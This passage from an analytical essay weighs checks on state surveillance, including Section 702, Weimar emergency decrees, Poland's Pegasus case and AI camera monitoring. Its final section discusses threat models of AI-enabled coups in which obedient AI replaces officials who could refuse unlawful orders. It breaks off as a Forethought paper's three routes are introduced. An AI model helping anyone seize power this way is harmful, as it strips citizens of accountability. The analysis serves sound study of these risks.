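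The FBI also misused it on a large scale. An April 2022 opinion by the surveillance court counted more than 278,000 improper searches, according to *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Locke Step. Agents had searched for people arrested in the 2020 racial justice protests, suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

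After these findings the numbers fell steeply. The count for 2022 comes from an official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, and the rest from ODNI:

| Year to the end of November | Search terms about Americans used by the FBI |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The figure for 2021 had been close to three million, more than half of it from one investigation into attempts to hack critical infrastructure. Each search term, such as a name or an email address, counts once, however many times agents used it.

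The FBI had begun to tighten its rules before Congress made many of them law in April 2024. Agents must now write down a reason for each search and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department must audit every search within 180 days. With narrow exceptions, agents may not run a search solely to find evidence of a crime. This looks like a success for review and disclosure, because the court found the abuses, the government published the court's opinion, and legislators angered by it changed the law.

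But the fall may be smaller than it looks, because searches that leave no record are presumably missing from the count. On 17 March 2026 the court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approval, written reason or record, according to press accounts summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The government had to release the ruling or a summary by 13 September, and two senators complained in late October that it had not.

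Privacy groups want a judge to approve each search for an American. A common objection is that judges approve too easily. Critics cite the wiretaps on Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which the surveillance court allowed on applications that contained 17 significant errors and omissions. Locke Step uses the same case to argue that requiring a judge's approval helps later review even if the judge is lenient. Because the FBI had to put its claims in a sworn document, an inspector could find and count the errors, and an FBI lawyer pleaded guilty to altering an email. A search without a warrant leaves an inspector only a log entry to review.

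Later review in the ordinary courts is much harder. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages.

### A watchdog with one member

Because the people under surveillance can't complain, accountability depends heavily on reviewers who can read classified files. One of these was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had judged the telephone records nearly useless. The AP reporter Eric Tucker wrote in 2023 that the board's three Democratic members had recommended that agencies get a court's approval before reading Americans' communications.

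In January 2025 President Trump pushed the three Democrats to resign and fired those who refused. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican, on a Board that needs three members to conduct oversight business. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ruled in May that the firings were unlawful because unlimited power to dismiss members would make the Board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court that covers Washington, suspended his order that summer while it considered the case.

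The law changed in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission, that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing a commissioner without cause. The ruling left open a possible exception for bodies that exercise no executive power, according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). The Board might qualify because it investigates and advises but can't give orders. In November the former members' lawyer argued before the appeals court that Congress had meant to keep the Board independent of the president (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

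The Board's staff published a report in April 2026 that largely praised Section 702 and warned that too few searches for Americans could mean missed threats. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) explains that staff issued it under a policy for periods when the Board has no quorum. The report may be right, but the members who had argued for court approval in 2023 were no longer on the Board to test its evidence, and readers without a security clearance can't test it either.

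### An expiry date that did not stop the surveillance

As another check, Congress gives Section 702 an expiry date, so the agencies have to ask for it again. It was due to expire on 20 April 2026, but legislators could not agree on a warrant requirement and passed two short extensions. *FISA* (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026) reports the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee as saying that the parties were close to another extension when Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had used his housing post to help start what AP called dubious mortgage-fraud investigations of people whom Trump saw as adversaries. Nearly all House Democrats and 19 Republicans voted against a temporary extension, and the law lapsed on 12 June.

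Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders already in force stay valid until they expire. The court reportedly gave its yearly approval in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, and companies still have to hand over messages. Jay Clayton, who replaced Pulte in July, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

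By then Democrats had won an election that would give them control of Congress in January, and some supporters of the programme wanted to renew it before then by adding it to the annual defence bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that this was still unsettled on 18 November. More than two dozen advocacy groups opposed the plan. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, they wrote that no legislator knows who will be president in future and that constitutional protections should not depend on who is.

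So the expiry date gave Congress leverage but no quick way to stop anything. That is probably a reasonable compromise as long as a government intends to obey the court's March deadline, but it would offer little protection against one that intended to ignore it.

### Weimar Germany: a president who could dismiss the checkers

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take emergency measures by decree. As a check, parliament could cancel any decree by majority vote. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article more than a hundred times, often against attempts to overthrow the republic, and parliament went on governing afterwards.

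In July 1930 the German parliament rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget. President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it by decree, and parliament cancelled the decree. Hindenburg then dissolved parliament and reissued the budget. At the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats mostly tolerated later decrees, partly because they feared what another election would bring. In 1932 parliament passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued 66 emergency decrees.

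In July 1932 President Hindenburg's new chancellor, Franz von Papen, used emergency powers under Article 48 to depose the elected government of Prussia, which covered three-fifths of Germany and had the country's largest police force. With about six million Germans out of work, the Prussian ministers doubted that a general strike would succeed as it had in 1920, so they went to court. In October the judges ruled partly in their favour, finding that Papen could not strip them of office but could take over their powers for a time, which left him in control of the police.

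Three months later Hitler became chancellor, and Hermann Göring took charge of those police. After a fire at the parliament building in February 1933, another decree under Article 48 suspended free speech and let police hold people without trial. In March parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. Police had already arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding.

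The Weimar Republic's collapse had causes beyond the wording of one constitutional article. From July 1932 Nazis and Communists together held most of the seats in parliament, so there was no majority that wanted to make the republic work. But by the time Hitler took office, conservatives who thought they could control him had made governing by decree routine for ministers and put the country's largest police force under Berlin's control.

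### Poland: checks that returned after an election

Poland shows how far a country can recover when a government does leave office. In 2017 its anti-corruption agency bought Pegasus, Israeli spyware that can copy everything on a phone and switch on its microphone. Part of the money came from a justice ministry fund for crime victims. By then, the ruling Law and Justice party had weakened the constitutional court and was taking more control over other judges.

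One target was Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's campaign for the 2019 election. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had hacked his phone 33 times that year. State television broadcast doctored versions of his messages during the campaign. Law and Justice won, though nobody can say whether the hacking affected the result.

Judges had approved the surveillance in most cases, but they did not understand what they were authorising because the applications omitted that it involved Pegasus. Citizen Lab's findings became public in December 2021, and the opposition-controlled Senate opened an inquiry that could not compel witnesses. Little more could happen until Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023 and left office that December.

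The new justice minister, Adam Bodnar, told parliament in April 2024 that the agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. A parliamentary committee with stronger powers began to question officials. Zbigniew Ziobro, who was justice minister when the ministry paid for the spyware, repeatedly failed to appear until police brought him before the committee in September 2025. Parliament lifted his immunity that November so that prosecutors could charge him with misusing the victims' fund, among other offences. He denies wrongdoing, and Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary granted him asylum in January 2026.

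The repair has been slow and legally awkward. In September 2024 the constitutional court, with judges chosen under Law and Justice, ruled that parliament had set up the committee unlawfully. The committee continued because the new majority did not regard the court as properly constituted. Carrying on may be justified, but the next government could use the same reasoning to ignore a court it dislikes.

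### When checks hold

Nixon handed over the recordings that ended his presidency because the Supreme Court ordered him to. Poland's Law and Justice party packed courts and spied on opponents, but it left office after losing an election. Both governments were bad in the sense that they evaded accountability where they could, but they could still be held accountable because they accepted defeat in a court or an election. In Germany, Papen formally accepted a court ruling on his takeover of Prussia but kept the powers he had seized. Under Hitler, there was soon nobody left who could bring a case against the government.

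This matters for *h*, the yearly harm under a bad government. Suppose a country spends half its bad years under governments that still obey courts and would do 2*g* of harm a year if unchecked, where *g* is the yearly benefit under a good government. It spends the other half under governments that obey nobody and do 20*g* of harm a year. If checks prevent 90 per cent of the harm in the first group and none in the second, the average yearly harm falls only from 11*g* to 10.1*g*.

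Checks do much better if they also stop governments of the first kind from turning into the second. If they cut the share of lawless years from half to a quarter, the average drops to about 5.2*g*. These numbers are invented, but judging by them, courts, watchdogs and elections seem to be valuable mainly because they keep rulers in a position where they can still be defeated. Once a ruler can't be defeated, the remaining protections are the refusal of officials and soldiers to carry out orders and the limits of the tools.

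## AI surveillance: who uses it, what it achieves and where it fails

Staff used to be the most important limit on surveillance. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and something like 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million people, and it still could not listen to every telephone call. Cameras, phones and payment cards have since made it easy to collect information about almost everyone. AI is now making it easy to examine and link that information, for example by working out that the man in one video owns a particular phone.

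### The cost of watching

In March 2026, Dwarkesh Patel estimated what it would cost to have AI watch every CCTV camera in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras and a model that examines one frame from each of them every ten seconds. Developers charge for models by the token, a small unit of text or image. Patel allowed 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of 10 cents per million tokens, which he gives as the price of a pretty good open-source model. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each camera would cost

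(31.5 million ÷ 10) frames × 1,000 tokens × $0.10 per million tokens ≈ $315 a year.

For 100 million cameras that comes to $31.5 billion, which Patel rounds to $30 billion. Hiring people to do the same job would be prohibitively expensive. If one guard could watch 50 screens, covering every camera around the clock would take about 8.4 million guards, or roughly one in twenty American workers.

Patel also assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year. The bill would then be $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028, and by 2030 he thinks it might be less than the cost of remodelling the White House. But if the price fell only threefold a year, the bill in 2030 would be about $390 million instead of about $3 million.

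The estimate covers only the cost of running the model. Most of the cameras are privately owned, and many aren't connected to any network, so an agency would also have to obtain and transfer the footage. Sampling one frame every ten seconds can miss someone walking past. Describing a frame is also easier than identifying the person in it or finding the same person on another camera. The $30 billion would therefore pay for a rough running description of what the cameras record, which isn't enough to track everyone.

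A government doesn't need to watch every camera to control its opponents, though. At $315 per camera per year, watching 1,000 cameras outside mosques, union offices and newspapers would cost $315,000 a year, about as much as employing three police officers.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on what such tools do for an autocracy comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts between those firms and police or other security agencies. They took 9,267 cases of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. Both datasets record the prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city.

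When a prefecture had one standard deviation more unrest, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might cause both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether other prefectures had unrest on the same day. Bad weather, for instance, can keep people at home on a day of protests but gives the police no reason to buy software. The estimated effect was larger in this analysis, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

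It was harder to test whether the purchases worked, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore measured how much unrest rose when the weather favoured it. The rise was about a quarter smaller where security agencies had already accumulated one standard deviation more AI. This was significant only at the 10 per cent level in the baseline version, though it was more strongly significant in some others. The rise was at least halved where agencies had accumulated both AI and high-resolution cameras, while cameras alone made no clear difference. This fits the idea that labour was the bottleneck, since extra footage did little without software to process it.

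AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no significant effect on unrest. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects well-run prefectures having both more technology and fewer protests. But prefectures did not acquire police AI at random, and those that bought a lot of it may also have been tightening control in other ways. The study checked police hiring and local leaders' promotion prospects, and neither explained the result. It does not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

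The study comes closer than the telephone records or the death tolls to measuring what a bad government gains from a particular tool. Some of that gain probably harms the public, because the unrest data include demands for material aid or a change of policy, and the technology suppressed some of those demands.

### Who buys it

Firms that won a security contract after local unrest produced about 49 per cent more software over the next two years and became three times as likely to start exporting. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) identified 1,636 international surveillance AI deals between 2008 and 2021, drawing mostly on company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

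China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after accounting for how it sells other advanced technologies. American exports showed no such difference. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest, and these purchases tended to coincide with declines in election quality. Mature democracies did not show this pattern.

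The average mature democracy imported more surveillance AI than the average for other countries, with 18.2 deals compared with 8.5. Mature democracies are richer and import more advanced technology in general. After allowing for this, Beraja and colleagues found that the other countries were only about 3 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI than their other purchases would suggest. The data also show who bought a system but not how they used it. The researchers assume that autocracies and weak democracies are the most likely to use it for repression. That assumption is reasonable, but it is part of the asymmetric-use claim, so anyone defending the claim has to prove it.

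Feldstein (2022), in *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*, made a broader count that includes systems countries built for themselves. He searched published sources for facial recognition, "smart city" sensor networks, data-driven policing and automated monitoring of social media, and found at least one of these in 97 countries, 52 of which V-Dem classified as democracies. V-Dem counted 89 democracies and 90 autocracies at the time, so about 58 per cent of democracies and 50 per cent of autocracies had such systems. In the first edition of the index, in 2019, he had found them in 51 per cent of advanced democracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies.

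The true gap may be smaller or even reversed, because journalists in a democracy can find and publish a police contract that would stay secret in a dictatorship. Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index* (2022) also counts a country once whether it has a few cameras at an airport or a system covering a whole province, and it doesn't distinguish legitimate from illegitimate uses. The index refutes the idea that only bad governments want these tools, but it can't show who gains most from them.

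### Six systems, from Amsterdam to Xinjiang

Looking at how governments use particular systems gets closer to that question. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six of them using official documents, audits, press investigations and human rights reports. They treated authoritarianism as a set of practices that any government might adopt, and looked for six:

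- executive control over force and threats
- weakened oversight
- safeguards that exist only for show
- control of information, including invasive monitoring
- punishing or intimidating people before they act
- excluding particular groups.

| System | Purpose | What Sania and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety, United States | Cameras that read licence plates | Private customers own much of the data, and police often give vague reasons for searches |
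| Live facial recognition vans, United Kingdom | Police compare passers-by with a list of suspects | Operators have wide discretion, with no dedicated law to limit it |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Flags welfare applications for possible fraud | Tests wrongly flagged more applicants without Dutch citizenship, and the city scrapped it |
| Lavender, Israel and Gaza | Marks people in Gaza as suspected militants and possible targets | Press investigations put its error rate at 10 per cent and the human check at about 20 seconds |
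| Sfera, Moscow | Lets metro passengers pay with their face | Police had used it to detain 141 people over protests by 2022, and arrested past protesters before holidays |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang | Combines biometric, medical, location and other records | Police use it to select Uyghurs for detention, often by crude rules |

Sania and colleagues found no clear divide between democracies and autocracies in the features that enable these practices, though they had expected a sharp one. Officials in both kinds of country linked separate databases, used civil records for policing and ignored safeguards that depended on their cooperation.

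The method makes some overlap likely because the researchers selected systems with enough public documentation to study, looked for features that could enable abuse, and left features that might prevent it for later work. With only six very different systems, they could not estimate how common any practice is. Despite the overlap, they report punishment before any offence only in Moscow and Xinjiang, and officials formally dismantled only the Amsterdam system, after audits for bias. Bias that makes an algorithm wrongly suspect foreigners is also different from deliberate targeting with cameras built to recognise Uyghurs.

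Lavender doesn't fit this pattern, because an elected government used it in a way that helped kill people on weak evidence. The Israeli military says that analysts check each target against legal criteria, but the investigations that Sania and colleagues cite found that some analysts checked little more than whether the target was male. The people Lavender marked could not vote in Israeli elections, much as the Boers in the British camps could not vote in British ones.

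### American federal agencies

Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities. Police departments, businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens buy them, own the recordings and can share them. Sania and colleagues found that this informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws and contract terms that restrict the use of licence-plate data. Police have to log a reason for each search, but many reasons are too vague for an auditor to judge, and Flock cannot detect misuse by its customers. FBI agents also had to write down their reasons when the bureau's searches for Americans under Section 702 fell steeply, but those reasons then had to be audited.

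The technology news site 404 Media reported in May 2025 that local police had run more than 4,000 searches of Flock's network for federal agencies or for immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract with Flock. That August, Flock acknowledged running trials with two federal agencies and paused the trials.

In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, which helps it choose whom to deport and track who has left. Its officers also carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with government photographs. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. The same month, 404 Media reported that the app had given two different names for one woman detained in Oregon.

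The State Department's use of AI is closer to what people fear from a bad government. In March 2025, Axios reported that the department would use AI to review tens of thousands of foreign students' social media accounts and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. In September, a federal district judge ruled that the administration's effort to deport non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment. A student in Moscow would have had little chance of winning such a ruling. But the ruling came after the arrests, when other students already had good reason to keep quiet.

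### A hundred plotters in a million people

The NSA's use of telephone records showed that it is hard to find people whom nobody yet suspects. Suppose a security service scans the records of a million people, of whom 100 are plotting an attack. Its software flags 99 per cent of the plotters and 1 per cent of everyone else. This produces 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, because innocent people far outnumber plotters. A flagged person has slightly less than a 1 per cent chance of being a plotter.

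A government that has to justify each accusation can't arrest someone on a 1 per cent chance that they are guilty. The list does narrow the search from one person in 10,000 to about one in 100, but if checking each person takes an investigator a week, it would keep more than 200 investigators busy for a year. The most useful next steps, such as tapping a phone, would usually require stronger grounds too.

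A government willing to punish all 10,098 people can stop 99 of the 100 plotters at once. Let *v* be what its ruler gains from jailing a plotter and *c* what he loses from jailing an innocent person. Jailing everyone on the list pays if

99 × *v* > 9,999 × *c*, which is the same as *v* > 101 × *c*.

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. For a government that accepts this, *c* is at least ten times *v*, about a thousand times too high for the mass arrest to be worthwhile. For a ruler who cares nothing for the innocent and expects no trouble from their families, *c* is almost zero. The same software, with the same errors, is therefore worth much more to that ruler than to the first government, which illustrates the asymmetric-use claim.

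### What false alarms cost a dictator

The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, think that false alarms are expensive for dictators too. Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which it flags them. If officials set it low, they punish many innocent people, who become resentful and learn that obedience won't keep them safe. If they set it high, they miss real opponents. The choice might look like this in the same population (the error rates are invented):

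| Threshold | Plotters flagged | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |
| Medium: 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| High: 50% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The table also shows that prediction can help a lawful government. With the high threshold, one in three people on its list is a plotter, which is enough to justify a closer look. A ruthless government still has an advantage, because it can set the threshold low and reach 49 more plotters.

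With a low threshold, repeated scanning flags more and more innocent people. If the software scans everyone once a month and its errors are independent, it will flag about 11 per cent of innocent people within a year and 45 per cent within five. In practice, it would wrongly flag some of the same people repeatedly, so the total number of people affected would be smaller. A dictator who jailed everyone the system flagged would soon turn many innocent people into enemies.

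Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that better AI can remove the problem, for three reasons. Active dissidents are rare, so false alarms will outnumber correct identifications. Once people know what the system looks for, they use coded language or leave their phones at home. And local officials distort the data, because their superiors reward them for reporting calm or vigilance.

Their claim that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events is too strong. The arithmetic depends on the false-alarm rate, and a rate of one in a million would produce only one false alert in the example. Software could predict plots that well only if plotters behaved differently enough from everyone else, and they have strong reasons not to. The points about adaptation and distorted data are therefore stronger than the one about rarity.

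Their main case is China's Covid health codes, which allowed or barred travel by showing green, yellow or red on a person's phone. Wrong codes left people in quarantine with no workable appeal, and anger at the controls grew into nationwide protests in November 2022. The government dropped most of the rules in December. It also detained or pressured some protesters, and it stayed in power. The protests were mainly against lockdowns, which people would have hated even if every code had been correct.

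In 2022, however, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. With nobody to stop them, the officials had deliberately put a public health tool to a new use, as people who worry about concentrated state power would predict.

Iran is better evidence of the limits of AI surveillance, because the government still needed soldiers and militias to stay in power. It installed cameras to find women who broke its dress code, but women kept defying the code, and in January 2026 huge protests spread to all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence and that the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

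### Finding people the state already wants

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can help autocrats identify people they already suspect. This is probably the more important use. Suppose police photograph 5,000 people at a banned protest, and software names 99 per cent of them correctly. Police have 4,950 correct names and 50 wrong ones. The software is as accurate as in the search for plotters, but nearly every accusation is now correct because everyone photographed did what the government wants to punish. The Moscow arrests are of this kind, and facial recognition probably reduced unrest in China in much the same way, by making it riskier to appear in a crowd.

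Accountable governments also benefit from using AI to identify people. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live facial recognition cameras scanned over three million faces in the year to September 2025, produced ten false alerts and led to 962 arrests. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, and the force's own figures don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed. Even so, the system is useful to a government that has to justify its arrests, because the police had a reason to look for each person before the camera found a match.

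This narrows the asymmetric-use claim. Prediction helps governments that can punish people without evidence far more than it helps lawful ones. Identification helps both kinds of government, and its harm depends on whom they are looking for. A government that jails only robbers and murderers has fewer people to find than one that also jails journalists, strikers and women who leave their hair uncovered.

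Regime type therefore predicts how governments use AI surveillance somewhat better than it predicts which governments own it, which it does poorly. It is least reliable when an elected government uses the tools on foreigners, as in Gaza or the review of student visas. A country's regime type can also change faster than its surveillance equipment. Sania and colleagues classed the United States as a liberal democracy, and Flock's cameras there were still in use on the same roads when V-Dem's 2026 report no longer classed it as one.

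A proper test would require data from many systems in many countries on how many people each system flagged, how many of those the authorities punished, and how many turned out to be innocent. Authorities in London publish some of this data for the city's cameras, but those in Moscow and Xinjiang publish nothing comparable, nor does ICE for Mobile Fortify.

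## What happens when AI replaces the people who could refuse an order

Software can identify a person in a crowd, but someone still has to arrest and guard them. Rulers have always needed people to do this work, and those people can refuse. David Hume thought this dependence limited even the harshest governments. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), he remarked that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards like men, by their opinion. Advanced AI might eventually do the guards' work.

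### Whose support a ruler needs

Selectorate theory in political science explains why it matters how many supporters a ruler depends on. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules determine the size of the winning coalition. In a one-party state, the winning coalition may be a handful of generals and party bosses.

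Suppose a leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can offer them $100 each instead, and they will prefer the money. If she needs 100 supporters, she can offer only $10 each, and they would rather have the public good. At 50 supporters, the two are worth the same. Leaders who depend on few people therefore tend to buy them off, while leaders who depend on many have to govern reasonably well.

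The size of the selectorate affects loyalty because a supporter who helps a challenger win can't be sure of a place in the new coalition. In the model, his chance is *W*/*S*, where *W* is the size of the winning coalition and *S* the size of the selectorate. If a leader needs ten supporters and could draw them from 1,000 people, each supporter has only a 1 per cent chance of keeping his place if he defects. He will probably stay loyal, even if the leader pays him little and keeps the rest.

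If machines took over the work of generals and police chiefs, *W* would fall. The theory predicts that the public would then get less and the remaining supporters would be more afraid to defect. This applies mainly to rulers who are willing to ignore elections, since a president who respects the result needs the same number of votes even if robots replace his soldiers. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* also questions how useful the theory's concepts are in autocracies without effective formal rules for replacing a leader, where one would most like to apply it.

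### East Germany's watchers and the march in Leipzig

The people who carry out a ruler's orders usually far outnumber the winning coalition. By 1988 East Germany had roughly one Stasi employee or informer for every 57 inhabitants, according to figures from BStU, the German agency that kept the Stasi's files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that about 620,000 people informed for the Stasi at some point during East Germany's existence.

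All these people could not keep the regime in power once it could not or would not use force. On 8 October 1989, after protests in several cities, party leader Erich Honecker ordered his regional secretaries to prevent further unrest. The next day was a Monday, when people in Leipzig regularly demonstrated after evening prayers. The authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers, Stasi troops and factory militiamen, and sent another 5,000 party members and officials to argue with the crowd. If a march formed, the police were to split it, surround each group and arrest the ringleaders.

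The authorities had expected up to 50,000 people, but more than 70,000 came. The historian Hertle thinks the size of the crowd broke the authorities' will to stop it (*Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*). At 6.35 p.m. the regional police chief got the interior minister's permission to switch from attacking the march to protecting his own men. By the time Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, rang back about whether to break up the march at the railway station, the marchers had already passed it.

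Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* says Honecker could not be reached by telephone, so the acting local party secretary revoked the order himself. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the conductor Kurt Masur had warned three party officials that afternoon that shooting could start a civil war, and local radio broadcast their joint appeal for calm.

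Some of the regime's men refused to take part. Five companies of the factory militia mustered only 40 to 58 per cent of their strength because half their members had stayed home or changed sides. But most of the police never had to decide whether to attack the crowd, because their commanders changed the order first.

Automation would therefore have removed only part of what protected the marchers. Robots would all have reported for duty, and officials might have thought they could control 70,000 people with them. But the police chief and the party secretary could still have called the robots off, unless Honecker could have commanded them directly from Berlin.

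### Fifty people or five

The fewer people who can refuse an unlawful order, the more likely it is to be carried out. Suppose an order needs the help of 50 people, any of whom can stop it by refusing. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the order has a 7.7 per cent chance (0.95⁵⁰) of being carried out. If AI that never refuses replaces 45 of them, that chance rises to 77 per cent (0.95⁵).

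People don't decide independently, though. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher, describes Naunihal Singh's theory of military coups to Daniel Filan. Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another and to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts this, soldiers who dislike the new ruler obey him because they expect everyone else to, and the same expectation had protected the old ruler before the announcement.

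Refusals are therefore likely to come together or hardly at all. Suppose that nine times in ten people expect obedience, and each refuses with a probability of only 1 per cent. One time in ten they expect resistance, and each refuses with a probability of 41 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, but the order's chances are very different:

| How the refusals are related | Order succeeds if it needs 50 people | If it needs 5 people | If it needs 1 person |
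|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7.7% | 77% | 95% |
| Partly linked | 54% | 86% | 95% |
| Everyone refuses or nobody does | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Fifty people are a much weaker safeguard than the simple calculation suggests, so replacing most of them also does less damage than it suggests.

Linked refusals have one advantage, because in practice a ruler can usually replace a few people who refuse. If he has substitutes for nine of the 50, at least ten have to refuse to stop him. That happens about once in 6,000 orders when refusals are independent, but about once in ten when they are partly linked, because almost every time people expect resistance, at least ten of them refuse. Civil servants in Berlin defeated the Kapp coup this way. But if the order needs only five people, the ruler can replace them all.

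Copies of one AI model are even more likely than soldiers to act alike, because they share the same training. Given the same order, 50 copies will mostly make the same choice, which will probably be to obey unless the model's developers have trained it to refuse unlawful orders.

### An obedient civil service

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, worries about AI doing routine government work rather than carrying out a coup. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), he imagines that AI has replaced the staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency. The agency's leaders could then open tax investigations into their political enemies on a large scale, with no employees to leak the plan or refuse to take part. Barak thinks current models can arguably already do much of the agency's work, or nearly can. The plan would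 not require robots, because the government already has armed people to enforce its decisions.

Training each AI agent to behave well might not solve the problem. An agent that receives one taxpayer's file may have no way to tell that its superiors chose that person for political reasons. Barak points out that a human inspector goes home, reads the news, and can work out what is going on.

This may be expecting too much of inspectors, who also see only their own files. In September 1972, President Nixon's counsel John Dean gave IRS head Johnnie Walters a list of Democrats to investigate. Walters took the list to Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe. The plan failed before any inspector heard of it. Replacing the inspectors with AI would have left this check in place, as long as the White House could not instruct the software without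 going through Walters.

Civil servants also slow governments down without refusing anything. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025), about the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, argues that a new president's orders often change little until public servants change what they do, and that the number and continuity of these workers keep government stable. If AI did their work, a president could change the government's behaviour at once. This would help a reformer with a popular programme as well as a would-be tyrant, and voters never elected the officials who obstruct either of them. But it would also give courts and legislators much less time to react.

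A government can also make it harder for officials to refuse orders without replacing anyone. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), by Maria Nagawa of Stanford University, argues that civil servants can resist abuses because politicians can't fully observe what they want or do. An official who dislikes an order can delay it or tell outsiders about it. During Trump's first term, for example, a career civil servant's disclosure drew attention to the attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine and led to impeachment proceedings, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

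Nagawa warns that AI can combine and analyse records about officials that were once kept in separate systems, which lets illiberal leaders identify and punish those they consider disloyal. If an order needed 50 people, each deciding independently, and fear of punishment cut each person's chance of refusing from 5 to 1 per cent, the chance that all 50 would comply would rise from 7.7 to 61 per cent. As in the search for plotters, the software would wrongly accuse many people, but a ruler who wants his officials to be afraid may not mind.

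### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out in detail how one person or a small group might use advanced AI to seize power. It concerns systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be too. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could get round this obstacle:

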